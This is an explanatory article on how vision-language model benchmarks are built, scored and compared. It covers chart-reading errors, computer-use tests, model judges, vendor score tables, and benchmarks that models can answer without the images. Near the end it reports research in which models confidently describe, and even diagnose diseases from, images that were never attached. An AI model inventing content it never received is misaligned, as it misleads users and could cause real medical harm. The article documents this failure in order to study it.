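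Small errors in reading a chart can also affect the score. If the chart shows Lyon at 75 and Nice at 30, the correct ratio is 2.5, and ChartQA's rule accepts answers from 2.375 to 2.625. A model that places the top of Nice's bar 16 pixels too high, the width of one patch in a typical image encoder, reads 34 instead of 30 and answers 2.2, which is wrong. But if it misreads both bars, taking Lyon as 79 and Nice as 32, it answers 2.47, which is marked correct.

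Models with very different abilities can get the same score. Suppose a chart question takes three steps, one of which is arithmetic. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, answers 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of these questions correctly. A model that makes mistakes only in the arithmetic, and gets that right 73% of the time, has the same score. Giving both models a calculator would raise the first model's score to 81% and the second's to 100%.

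Printing values on a chart changes what a question about it tests. If the values appear above the bars, a model can read the text and ignore the axis and the bar heights. *ChartAgent* (2025), which describes a system for answering chart questions, therefore used two benchmarks in which most charts have no printed values. In one of them, ChartBench, more than 75% of the images have none.

Evaluators can also separate the steps by doing some of them for the model. When Masry and colleagues gave their best 2022 model the table of numbers behind each chart as well as the picture, its score rose from 45.5% to 61.8%. Accurate values fixed about 30% of its errors, so the rest must have had other causes, such as questions that needed several calculations in a row.

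Another method is to classify errors by hand. Yue and colleagues had experts examine 150 of GPT-4's wrong answers on MMMU. They attributed 35% to misreading the image, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning. The boundaries between these categories are partly a matter of judgement. They counted the double circles as missing knowledge, but someone else might say that the model misread the diagram.

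Yuan and colleagues broke down Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors in the same way in 2026. Faulty reasoning caused 41.5% of them, faulty perception 22.8%, and missing knowledge 17.9%. The rest were misunderstandings and miscalculations. The 2026 questions came from many benchmarks, and the researchers had removed the easy ones, so comparing the two breakdowns doesn't prove that vision improved faster than reasoning.

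A third approach is to give the model more time to think. Yuan and colleagues ran five models at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. The average score rose from 38.9% to 49.1% on science and mathematics questions, but only from 59.2% to 60.7% on visual perception questions. More thinking evidently helps much more with the calculation at the end of a chart question than with finding the bars.

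### Operating a computer from screenshots

Before models accepted images, testers could only give them tasks with a text interface. Google's hacking exercises for Gemini took place on a command line, which displays only text. Most office work happens in programs with windows, menus and buttons. To test a text-only model on one of these, someone first had to describe the screen in words or build a connection between the model and the program.

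A model that accepts images can operate software through screenshots. It receives a picture of the screen and replies with an action, such as a click at a certain position or a few typed words. A small program carries out the action, takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model. This loop works with any software that a person can use with a screen, mouse and keyboard, so evaluators can test models on the software people use at work.

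*OSWorld* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 369 computer tasks. Most run on Ubuntu, a Linux system. *Agent S* (2024) lists the programs they use as the LibreOffice suite, the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird mail program, the GIMP image editor and a few others. Some tasks involve several programs.

*AgentStore* (2024) explains that each task has a plain-language instruction and its own scoring script. One instruction might be to crop a photograph to a square in GIMP and save it under a new name. The script would then open the saved file and compare its width with its height. The score does not depend on which menus the model used, and the model gets no credit if it doesn't save the file.

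People completed about 72% of the OSWorld tasks, and the best model at the benchmark's release completed about 12%. In October 2024, Anthropic released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a feature called computer use, which developers could use to have the model operate a computer through screenshots. Anthropic reported that the model completed 14.9% of the OSWorld tasks, about 55 of 369, and 22.0% when it could take more steps.

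The scores are low partly because each task needs many actions. If a model gets each action right 95% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it has a 0.95¹⁵, or 46%, chance of completing a 15-action task. At 99% per action, the chance rises to 86%. Models can sometimes notice and undo a wrong click, so one mistake doesn't always fail the task, but small gains in reading the screen can still produce large gains in the score.

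That may help explain how quickly the scores rose. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.7% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark. Humans scored about the same on the original.

Many systems tested on OSWorld receive the accessibility tree as well as screenshots, so not every score measures how well a model reads a screen. Operating systems provide the tree, a text description of buttons and fields, for blind users' screen readers. It lets a model find a "Save" button by its name and listed coordinates without recognising it in the picture. *Agent S* used both the tree and screenshots, while Anthropic's 14.9% is for screenshots alone.

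Other researchers soon extended the approach to more software. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) built on OSWorld's framework to test models on Windows, which it says runs on 73% of computers. The benchmark began with 154 tasks.

### From questions to finished work

People who read charts at work usually have to use them to produce something, such as a cost estimate or a slide deck. Google DeepMind's Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark, or MKA, tests this kind of work with 200 tasks, 20 from each of ten sectors such as construction, healthcare and law (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, *MKA*, 2026). Professionals with at least five years of experience wrote the tasks and spent three to eight hours on each, including solving it themselves. Google keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination and has published ten others as examples.

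In one published example, the model plays an analyst who has to find council buildings suitable for solar panels. It gets nine files, including an unlabelled map, outlines of buildings and protected areas, aerial height measurements and a register of the council's property. It must first recognise that the map shows Nottingham, then combine the files and write a Word report with maps and a ranking of the five best buildings.

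The model works as an agent, with up to 250 turns to run code, search the web and open images before it submits its work. In 88% of the tasks, it has to submit a file, such as a spreadsheet, a PDF or a presentation.

No answer key can cover a whole report, so the task's author breaks the requirements into yes-or-no criteria, about 71 per task on average. Each has a weight from 1 to 5. If criterion j has weight wⱼ, and sⱼ is 1 when the work meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the score for the task is

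W = Σ wⱼsⱼ / Σ wⱼ.

For example, if work meets criteria with weights of 5 and 1 but fails one with a weight of 3, it scores 6/9, or 67%. *Claude Fable 5.2 edges Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's benchmark* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Google's announcement that factual accuracy makes up 75% of the weight and visual design 25%.

Singh and colleagues divided the criteria into two kinds by running four earlier or smaller models three times on every task. If all four models met a criterion in at least two of their three runs, it became a regression criterion. The 6,396 regression criteria test whether a new model has lost abilities its predecessors had. The other 7,888 are climb criteria, which at least one of the four models did not meet reliably. Only the climb criteria count toward the headline score.

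| Model | Climb criteria | Regression criteria | All criteria | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 56.6% | 95.7% | 73.3% | $35.28 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.3% | 96.4% | 71.9% | $5.63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.0% | 95.8% | 71.0% | $10.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.2% | 95.2% | 69.3% | $6.03 |

The headline score of 57% for Claude Fable 5.2 understates how much of the work it got right, because it leaves out nearly everything that earlier models could already do. Its score on all criteria was 73%, but a cost estimate that meets 73% of its criteria may still contain an error that makes it useless. Singh and colleagues do not report how often a model met every criterion for a task.

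The top three models are too close to rank. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 2.2 points on the climb criteria, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.9 to +5.5. Artificial Analysis, the testing company that hosts the public leaderboard, found in *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) that no model led in all ten sectors. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon was best in healthcare and Claude Opus 5.5 was best in construction.

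### A model as judge

Two hundred tasks with 71 criteria each require more than 14,000 judgements for every model tested. Human experts would be slow and expensive, and a simple script cannot decide whether a chart in a slide deck is legible. MKA therefore uses another model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, as a judge. It looks at the rendered pages, runs code to inspect details such as spreadsheet formulas, and marks each criterion as met or not met. The judge never receives the task's input files, but each criterion includes what it should find, such as a value and a tolerance, so it does not have to solve the task again.

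To check the judge, Singh and colleagues had three human experts grade work from 50 tasks. The judge agreed with the majority of experts on 96.2% of the criteria, while the experts agreed with each other on 99.8%. The judge was too lenient more often than too strict, and it passed 7.1% of the criteria that the experts had marked as failed.

An error rate of 3.8% hardly affects an average over 14,000 criteria, but it matters a lot for a single piece of work. The judge wrongly failed 2.1% of the criteria that the experts had passed. If these errors were independent, a flawless report with 71 criteria would have only about a 22% chance (0.979⁷¹) of getting full marks. This is one reason Singh and colleagues did not count perfectly completed tasks.

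The judge could also favour models from its own company. Google chose a judge from outside the Gemini family to avoid this. Singh and colleagues see no sign that GPT-6 Luna favoured OpenAI's models, since GPT-6 Astra came last, but this is weak evidence because GPT-6 Astra might have scored even lower with a different judge. The comparison with human experts is more reassuring, although it covers only a quarter of the tasks and mostly the more important criteria.

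Singh and colleagues also tested whether the tasks require looking at pictures by removing Gemini 4 Carbon's tool for opening images but leaving its programming tools. Its score on the climb criteria fell by 5.9 points, and it produced 40% more output. The model had worked around the restriction, for instance by writing code that turned parts of an image into patterns of text characters, which it could read. This sometimes worked on clean technical drawings but failed on photographs and medical images, where the score fell by 34 to 72 points in the examples they examined.

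## Why could the vendors' scores not be compared?

In 2024, a vendor launching a model usually published a table comparing the new model's scores with its competitors'. The vendor tested its own model and copied the other scores from the competitors' announcements. For example, Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* (June 2024) cites OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4o's scores and Google's report for Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Such a table combines results from tests that different companies ran in their own ways, even though it looks like the result of one test.

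### What five vendors reported

At least four image benchmarks have scores from all five vendors below. The Llama figures are Meta's own, as quoted in *Pixtral 12B*.

| Model | MMMU | MathVista | ChartQA | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 63.8 | 85.7 | 92.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.2 | 63.9 | 87.2 | 93.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3 | 67.7 | 90.8 | 95.2 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 64.5 | 70.5 | 88.3 | 96.5 |
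| Llama 3.2 90B | 60.3 | 57.3 | 85.5 | 90.1 |

Anthropic explains part of the protocol for the first three rows. The prompts contained no solved examples, and on MMMU, MathVista and ChartQA the models reasoned step by step before answering. But Anthropic does not give the wording of the prompts or explain how a program found the answer in each reply. The results table in Alibaba's *Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) has no notes on prompts or examples.

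A fifth benchmark, AI2D, tests models on science diagrams. Wang and colleagues' table lists two scores each for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (80.2 and 94.7) and GPT-4o (84.6 and 94.2). Anthropic and OpenAI published the higher scores. The table does not explain the lower ones, which presumably come from a different version of the test. Qwen2-VL 72B has a single score, 88.1, so whether it ranks well above or well below both competitors depends on which of their scores are used.

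Vendors also chose which benchmarks to report. Anthropic published five for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which beat GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on four. Alibaba's table has 22 rows. On Anthropic's five benchmarks, Qwen2-VL 72B beats both GPT-4o and Claude only on DocVQA and MathVista, though the AI2D comparison is unclear. It leads on 13 of the 15 other rows that include a score for at least one of these competitors. Alibaba did report the rows where it lost, but a reader who counts wins would get a very different impression from each list.

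Some tables mixed protocols within a single row. In the launch comparison for Claude 3 Opus, which the software company Klu reproduces, GPT-4 with vision had four solved examples in its ChartQA prompt, while Opus had none. Google's Gemini report has the same mismatch on ChartQA. Solved examples usually help by showing the model what form the answer should take, so GPT-4 may have had an advantage, but the table doesn't show how large it was.

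Even the model's name can be ambiguous. Modular, another software company, gives an MMMU score of 41.7% for Llama 3.2 11B, while *Pixtral 12B* gives Meta's score as 50.7%. Meta's *Llama 3.2 11B Vision* describes two versions of the model, one pretrained and one trained further to follow instructions. The lower score probably belongs to the pretrained version, but someone comparing the two numbers might think one of the companies had made a mistake.

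### Mistral's re-evaluation

While preparing to launch its model Pixtral 12B, Mistral tested 12 other models and found that some scored far below their published results. The paper *Pixtral 12B* describes these tests, which used five public benchmarks: the four in the table above and VQAv2, a set of questions about everyday photographs. On each benchmark, every model got the same prompt and scoring rule.

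Mistral compared vague prompts with explicit ones that specify the answer format. A vague prompt might say "Select the correct answer from the options above" without asking for a letter. The explicit prompt for MMMU tells the model to describe the image, reason step by step and end with "Final Answer:" followed by a single letter or a number without a unit.

| Model | ChartQA, vague | ChartQA, explicit | Change | MMMU, vague | MMMU, explicit | Change |
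|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.6 | 87.6 | +48.0 | 48.6 | 68.0 | +19.4 |
| GPT-4o | 58.0 | 85.1 | +27.1 | 55.0 | 68.6 | +13.6 |
| Pixtral 12B | 84.3 | 81.8 | −2.5 | 45.8 | 52.0 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 83.4 | 41.2 | −42.2 | 46.7 | 48.1 | +1.4 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 3.9 | 33.8 | +29.9 | 27.0 | 53.7 | +26.7 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.0 | 14.8 | +14.8 | 20.7 | 23.0 | +2.3 |

On ChartQA, changing the prompt almost reverses the ranking of the top four models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes fourth with the vague prompt, at less than half of Pixtral's score, and first with the explicit one. Qwen2-VL 7B drops from second to fourth. Mistral suggests that smaller models may do worse with explicit prompts because these differ from the prompts in their training data.

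### How a correct answer loses its point

Suppose a bar chart shows bicycle sales in ten cities, and a model must count the cities where sales exceeded 50,000. The model reads the chart correctly and writes "Answer: 6". Mistral's strict scoring program gives it no credit because the response doesn't contain the words "Final Answer:".

Mistral rescored the same replies with three increasingly lenient rules. Level 1 also accepts "Answer:" without "Final". Level 2 ignores formatting such as bold type, which Llama models often add. Level 3 accepts a reply if the correct answer appears anywhere in it.

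| Reply | Strict | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final Answer: 6 | right | right | right | right |
| Answer: 6 | wrong | right | right | right |
| Answer: 6, with "Answer:" in bold | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| The answer is 6. | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| Final Answer: 6000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |

The last row shows why Mistral treats level 3 only as an upper bound. The program finds the character 6 inside 6000 and gives credit for an answer that is a thousand times too large.

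These rules changed some scores by more than 30 points. Qwen2-VL 7B rose from 41.2% to 73.8% on ChartQA when the program stopped requiring the word "Final". Llama 3.2 11B scored 14.8% under the strict rule, then 20.4%, 29.9% and 78.5% under successively looser rules. Its true accuracy on ChartQA therefore lies between about 30% and 79%, a range far wider than the gap between any two models in the vendors' launch scores. Pixtral gained only 0.2 points from the most lenient rule.

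Mistral then tried to reproduce each vendor's published scores by adapting the prompt and the scoring rule to the model. Llama 3.2 90B reached 91.7% on ChartQA this way, compared with 33.8% under the common protocol and the 85.5% Meta had reported. The highest of these scores would have placed it first in the launch table, and the lowest would have placed it last by more than 50 points.

Some of the adaptations made the questions easier. For Qwen2-VL 7B, Mistral changed the prompt according to the expected answer, for example by asking for a number with two decimal places. Such a prompt contains information about the answer, so a vendor that uses it raises its score without improving its model.

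### How far to trust a competitor's test

Mistral had an incentive to choose a protocol that suited Pixtral, because it was competing with the companies whose models it re-scored and its report presents Pixtral as the best model of its size. But Mistral published its prompts and code, so the other companies could check the results. It also chose its explicit prompts to reproduce the published scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than to maximise Pixtral's.

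Mistral reproduced GPT-4o's published scores to within a point on MMMU, MathVista and ChartQA, but its results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 3.3 points below Anthropic's on MathVista and 3.2 below on ChartQA. Both models scored below their published figures on DocVQA, GPT-4o by 3.9 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 4.9. *Pixtral 12B* states that the smaller Claude 3 Haiku roughly matched its published scores everywhere except on ChartQA, but the report's own results show 74.6% on DocVQA against Anthropic's 88.8%. The DocVQA prompt may have been part of the problem, since it was a single line asking for "a single word or phrase" and was much less explicit than the others.

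The comparison between Pixtral 12B and Qwen2-VL 7B depends on whether following the answer format counts as part of the ability being tested. Under the common strict protocol, Pixtral wins on four of the five benchmarks. With prompts and scoring adapted to it, Qwen2-VL 7B wins on four of the five, including MathVista by 63.7% to 58.3%. This second comparison is unfair to Pixtral, since Mistral did not adapt the prompts or scoring for its own model. A developer whose program needs answers in a fixed form may well prefer the strict result. But for someone who wants to know which model reads charts better, a correct answer should count even if it lacks the word "Final".

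### One protocol for 22 models

Researchers from Stanford and three other organisations, who had no model of their own to promote, built a common test. *VHELM* (2024) reports results for 22 models from six developers on 21 existing datasets, grouped under nine aspects: visual perception, knowledge, reasoning, bias, fairness, multilinguality, robustness, toxicity and safety. The researchers gave the models no solved examples, and they published the prompts, the code and every reply.

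The models were ranked by win rate, the chance that a model beats another one picked at random from the group. For instance, a model that beats 15 of the other 21 on a dataset has a win rate of 71%. GPT-4o's May version had the highest average, 79%, and came first in knowledge, reasoning, visual perception and robustness, but no model was best on every aspect. The bias dataset asks questions such as whether a person in a picture is a dentist or a dental hygienist, and the correct answer is that this is unclear. GPT-4o's August version gave that answer 95.4% of the time, the May version 87.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 61.4% and Claude 3 Haiku 8%.

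The finding that no model is best at everything rests partly on limited evidence, because bias, toxicity and safety were each measured with a single dataset. The toxicity dataset tests whether models can identify hateful memes. IDEFICS 2, a small open model near the bottom of the overall ranking, scored highest on it with 62.2%, less than a point ahead of GPT-4 with vision. A win rate also doesn't show how large each win was, and it depends on which other models are in the group, since adding weak models raises the win rate of all the strong ones.

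*VHELM* makes it possible to compare three protocols on the same models:

| Benchmark and model | Vendor's own | Mistral | VHELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, GPT-4o | 69.1 | 68.6 | 64.0 |
| MMMU, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| MathVista, GPT-4o | 63.8 | 64.6 | 55.1 |
| MathVista, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.7 | 64.4 | 57.5 |

All four scores are lowest in VHELM, probably because VHELM tried to imitate ordinary users and often asked for only the letter of the answer, while Anthropic and Mistral let the models reason first. The order of the two models also changes on MMMU, where GPT-4o leads in the first two columns and Claude leads in the third. These leads are too small to mean much, because on 900 questions chance alone can easily move a score of about 65% by three points in either direction.

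Testing models under the same protocol does not guarantee a fair comparison. On RealWorldQA, a benchmark of spatial questions about photographs, GPT-4o scored 47.6% in VHELM and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 58.6%. Wang and colleagues list the two in the opposite order, with 75.4% for GPT-4o and 60.1% for Claude. GPT-4 Turbo scored 6.5% in VHELM, although it did well on most of the other datasets. VHELM required an exact match on this benchmark, so GPT-4 Turbo probably lost most of its points because of the form of its answers. The researchers noticed a similar problem in open models, which often wrote long sentences when the prompt asked for a single option or number.

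The researchers also acknowledge that automatic scoring makes mistakes, that coverage of toxicity and safety is thin, and that vendors could train their models to do well on the datasets. They also finished testing on 17 September 2024, eight days before Meta released Llama 3.2.

### Shared code, judges and votes

When a vendor publishes its evaluation code, others can repeat its tests, including competitors. OpenAI published its code for several text benchmarks, so Anthropic could see how OpenAI had tested GPT-4o on MMLU, the exam benchmark. Anthropic published three MMLU scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 90.4% with five solved examples and step-by-step reasoning, 88.7% with only the examples, and 88.3% with only the reasoning. OpenAI's code used reasoning without examples, so the matching scores are 88.3% for Claude and 88.7% for GPT-4o, and using Claude's highest score instead would wrongly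 rank Claude first.

Publishing evaluation code does not settle which prompt is fair to models that work best with different formats, or show whether the test questions were in a model's training data. It also does not make scores comparable if each vendor publishes its own code. Even with shared code, a multiple-choice test does not measure how well a model writes the long answers that people usually want from an assistant.

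Mistral tried to measure those longer answers with MM-MT-Bench, a set of 92 conversations about charts, tables, PDF pages, diagrams and other images. *Pixtral 12B* says that a judge model, GPT-4o, compares each reply with a reference answer and rates it from 1 to 10 for correctness and completeness, so a reply such as "The answer is 6" can get full credit. GPT-4o itself had the highest average, 7.72, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 7.50. A lead that small could be due to the judge preferring its own style.

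Only 23 of the 92 conversations have more than one turn. In those, the test replaces the model's earlier replies with the reference answers, so a model that misreads a chart in its first reply works from the reference answer in its second. This makes scoring easier, but the benchmark can't measure whether a model corrects its own mistakes.

Blind voting needs neither a prompt template nor an answer key. On the vision leaderboard of LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, people vote on unnamed models' replies to questions about images. The votes become Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the expected share of votes for A is

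1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

In October 2024, GPT-4o had a rating of 1208 and Pixtral had 1076. This 132-point difference means voters should prefer GPT-4o about 68% of the time. Pixtral led Llama 3.2 90B by five points, which corresponds to an expected 50.7% of the votes between them.

Voting largely removes the problem with answer formats, because a person understands "The answer is 6". Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2-VL 7B had nearly equal ratings, 1032 and 1040, even though their strict ChartQA scores were 14.8% and 41.2%. Under the most lenient rule they scored 78.5% and 77.5%, which fits the voters' opinion much better.

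However, voters may prefer a confident, well-written reply without checking every number in it, and one reply can win even if both are wrong. LLaVA-OneVision 72B, a large open model, beat Pixtral on MMMU, DocVQA and VQAv2, but its rating was 84 points lower, so voters would choose Pixtral about 62% of the time. The rating doesn't reveal whether voters preferred Pixtral's writing or an ability that the three benchmarks missed. It is also a single number for whatever mix of images people uploaded, so it is of little use to a hospital or law firm that wants to know how well a model handles its own documents.

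Mistral found a correlation of 0.91 between these ratings and the scores on MM-MT-Bench. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a perfectly straight line.) The judge model therefore seems to rank models overall much as human voters do. But the correlation would be just as high if the judge and the voters both favored good writing over accuracy.

### What differs between protocols in 2026

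Independent companies now test many vendors' models under one protocol. Artificial Analysis does this for MKA's professional tasks, and Vals AI published its own MMMU comparison in March 2025. Vendors have also become somewhat more open. In its report on Nova Premier, a 2025 model, Amazon used an asterisk to mark the scores for Claude and GPT-4.5 that it had measured itself.

Independent testers still have to check their results for technical failures. Vals AI's *Llama 3.2 Vision (90B)* lists an MMMU score of 0.0%, compared with the 60.3% that Meta reported. Even random guessing would score higher, so poor vision can't explain the zero. Most likely the scoring program failed to recognise the answers or the model never returned any. Vals AI also gives OpenAI's o1 an accuracy of 77.7% in one place and 76.4% in another.

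The wording of prompts may matter less than it used to. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Garjani and colleagues, 2025) tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and Meta on standard computer vision tasks in one framework, and found that better models were less sensitive to changes in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 48 points in Mistral's results because a vague prompt left out information it needed to satisfy the scoring program, and even a very capable model can't reliably guess which format a program expects.

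The choice of reasoning effort now matters more. By late 2025, Amazon let customers control how much its Nova 2 models reasoned, and other vendors offered similar settings. In the MMGist study, high effort added ten points on science and mathematics questions, more than the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on MMMU in 2024. Giving every model the same setting does not make their scores fully comparable, because "high" can mean very different amounts of computation at different companies. On MKA, Claude Fable 5.2 narrowly beat Gemini 4 Carbon but cost about six times as much per task. A tester could instead give every model the same budget, which might change the ranking.

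Tools also affect scores. A model that can run code can enlarge the corner of a chart before reading it, or measure the height of a bar in pixels, while a model without tools has to rely on the image tokens it received. A score obtained with tools is useful for judging what the whole system can do, but it reveals less about the model's own vision.

Even the image may differ from model to model. If a tester shrinks a page from 3,000 to 1,000 pixels wide, a letter 12 pixels high shrinks to four and may become unreadable. In *HumanSightBench*, a benchmark of simple visual questions, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave three of eight models resized images and the other five the originals. GPT-6 Astra, which received the originals, came first, only 1.7 points ahead of Qwen-3.8-Max in second, which received resized images. Su and colleagues warn that their results compare combinations of model and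 image setting, so the small lead does not show which model has better vision.

Su and colleagues also gave each model three tries per question and counted the question as solved if at least one was correct, a measure known as pass@3. If a model has a 50% chance on every try and the tries are independent, its pass@3 score is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Comparing that with another model's single-try score would repeat the mistake of the 2024 launch tables. They largely avoided the older problem with answer formats by using a language model as the judge and telling it to accept equivalent answers, such as "6.0" and "6".

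## Does a high score on an image test show that the model used the image?

A model can score well above chance on an image test without seeing the images. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 text-only language models on six image benchmarks, giving them the questions and answer options but not the pictures. On MMMU, a college-level benchmark, Google's text-only Gemini Pro scored 42.9%, compared with 22.1% for random guessing. The version of Gemini Pro that accepts images scored 44.4% with the pictures, only 1.5 points more.

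They also ran 16 multimodal models with and without the pictures. These are the results for GPT-4 with vision, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Material | With images | Without images | Random guessing | Gain from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | college subjects | 53.6 | 45.1 | 22.1 | 8.5 |
| AI2D | science diagrams | 75.3 | 62.5 | 23.8 | 12.8 |
| ScienceQA | school science | 81.4 | 68.2 | 24.2 | 13.2 |
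| MathVista | mathematics with figures | 44.7 | 25.4 | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| SEED | everyday images | 71.6 | 28.4 | 24.3 | 43.2 |
| MMBench | everyday images | 69.6 | 17.6 | 0.0 | 52.0 |

Random guessing scores zero on MMBench because the test repeats each question with the options in a different order and gives credit only if every answer is right. The images helped GPT-4 least on tests of academic knowledge and most on tests of everyday images.

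Some questions contain their own answer, such as "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" Others need only general knowledge, such as one that asks for the capital of Nebraska. Chen and colleagues suggest asking instead for the capital of the area highlighted in the picture. To find out how common such questions are, they ran eight of the stronger language models on each benchmark. At least six of the eight correctly answered 57.2% of the ScienceQA questions and 46.2% of the AI2D questions.

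They also found signs of contamination. One question cannot be answered without its picture, yet 16 of the 22 language models got it right, presumably from memory. To estimate how much a model had memorised during its training on images, they compared three scores: the model's score with images (S_v), its score without them (S_wv), and the score of the language model it was built on (S_t). The gain from images is S_v − S_wv, and the leakage is S_wv − S_t, or zero if that is negative. Sphinx-X-MoE, an open model, scored 44.8% on MMMU with images and 43.6% without, while its underlying language model scored 25.7%. Its gain was therefore 1.2 points and its leakage 17.9.

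The leakage figure is probably too high, because an image-free baseline depends on the prompt as much as an ordinary score does. The same language model scored 35.1% on MMMU when the prompt included two solved examples, so more than half of the 17.9 points may come from refusals and badly formatted answers, which training on image questions would also reduce.

### Repairing the questions

Chen and colleagues pooled 22,401 questions from the six benchmarks and kept the 11,607 that at most two of their eight language models answered correctly. Three experts then selected 1,500 of these for a new benchmark called MMStar. The 22 language models scored between 7.2% and 26.4% on it, close to chance or below. Some probably scored below chance because they often refused to answer. GPT-4 with vision scored 57.1% with high-resolution images.

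*MMEVALPRO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) keeps existing questions and adds two more to each. One tests perception and the other tests knowledge, and a person would need both answers to solve the original. If the original asks for the third angle of a triangle in a drawing, the perception question might ask which two angles have their sizes marked, and the knowledge question might ask what the angles of a triangle add up to. A model gets credit only if it answers all three correctly. The benchmark has 2,138 such triplets, built on questions from MMMU, ScienceQA and MathVista.

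On the original MMMU questions, GPT-4o scored 54.9% with images and 46.1% without. On the triplets built from them, it scored 25.1% with images and 8.7% without, so the gap grew from about 9 points to 16. One reason is that guessing helps much less on triplets, since a guesser facing three four-option questions gets them all right only one time in 64. Requiring three right answers also lowers the scores of models that do use the picture. A model that gets each question right 80% of the time, independently of the others, would score only 51%. The triplet score is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how many problems a model can solve.

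Huang and colleagues also checked how many of the original questions people could answer without the picture. They found 43.1% in ScienceQA but only 3.0% in MMMU, where GPT-4o scored 46.1% without images. If a quarter of guesses are right, GPT-4o must have answered about 28% of the MMMU questions correctly without guessing, and people would have needed the picture for most of those. The model may have memorised some of the answers and inferred others from hints in the options.

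Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried to fix MMMU itself in *MMMU-Pro*. One MMMU question shows a cartoon in which a figure represents the Grange, and asks which group supported the Grange most strongly. Without the cartoon, the language model Llama 3 identified the Grange as a farmers' organisation and picked "Western farmers". To remove questions that can be answered without the image, Yue and colleagues gave four open language models every question without its picture, ten times each. They dropped a question if at least three of the models answered it correctly more than five times.

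Yue and colleagues drew 1,800 questions from the rest, and experts used GPT-4o to help raise the number of options from four to ten. The experts also removed 70 questions with no clear connection to their pictures, which left 1,730. Annotators then photographed or took a screenshot of each question on a screen to make a second version of the test, in which the model receives the question only as an image. The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of the scores on the ten-option version and the screenshot version. Yue and colleagues report results on a four-option version only for comparison.

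GPT-4o scored 69.1% on MMMU, 64.7% on the filtered questions with four options, 54.0% with ten options and 49.7% on the screenshots. Part of the drop from 64.7% to 54.0% occurs because a guess is less likely to be right when there are more options. Random choice gets 24.9% on the four-option version and 12.8% on the ten-option version, where some questions have fewer than ten options. If GPT-4o could answer 53% of the questions without guessing and guessed the rest at random, it would score 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.249 = 64.7% with four options and 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.128 = 59.0% with ten. That accounts for about half of the drop, and the other half probably comes from new wrong options that the model could not rule out.

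*LIME* (Zhu, Zang and colleagues, 2024) filtered ten benchmarks and removed 76% of the material. It dropped questions that were too easy or faulty and questions that language models could answer from the text alone. It kept 443 of the 9,000 questions in POPE, a set of true-or-false questions about images.

### Descriptions of pictures that nobody supplied

Such a filter can only catch questions that the language models of its time can answer, and later models can answer more. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested models from late 2025 on 200 questions about pictures without attaching the pictures. Asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas plate, BYR 3342. Asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. On average, every model confidently described the missing picture in more than 60% of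 cases. When the prompt also told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most described a missing picture 90 to 100% of the time.

Asadi and colleagues sent these questions through the programming interfaces. The companies' chat apps reported the missing picture more often, but adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt brought their rates close to those of the programming interfaces. Answering as if a picture were there could do real harm if an upload fails and the user doesn't notice. Asadi and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached, when none was, and asked it to diagnose a skin photograph, an electrocardiogram, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a tissue slide, 200 times each. It diagnosed diseases more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis, and its common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack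 that needs immediate treatment.

Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks, three of them medical and two based on video. Without images, the models kept 70 to 80% of their normal scores on average. That share ranged from 60 to 99% across individual benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones.

In one experiment, they took a text-only model, the three-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with all the X-rays removed. On questions it had not trained on, the model beat every large multimodal model in the comparison, and it beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

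The small model had learned which answers tend to go with which questions in the benchmark. The radiologists had not studied 100,000 examples and presumably answered from the X-rays. The result therefore shows that the benchmark is badly flawed, but it doesn't show whether the large models read X-rays well.

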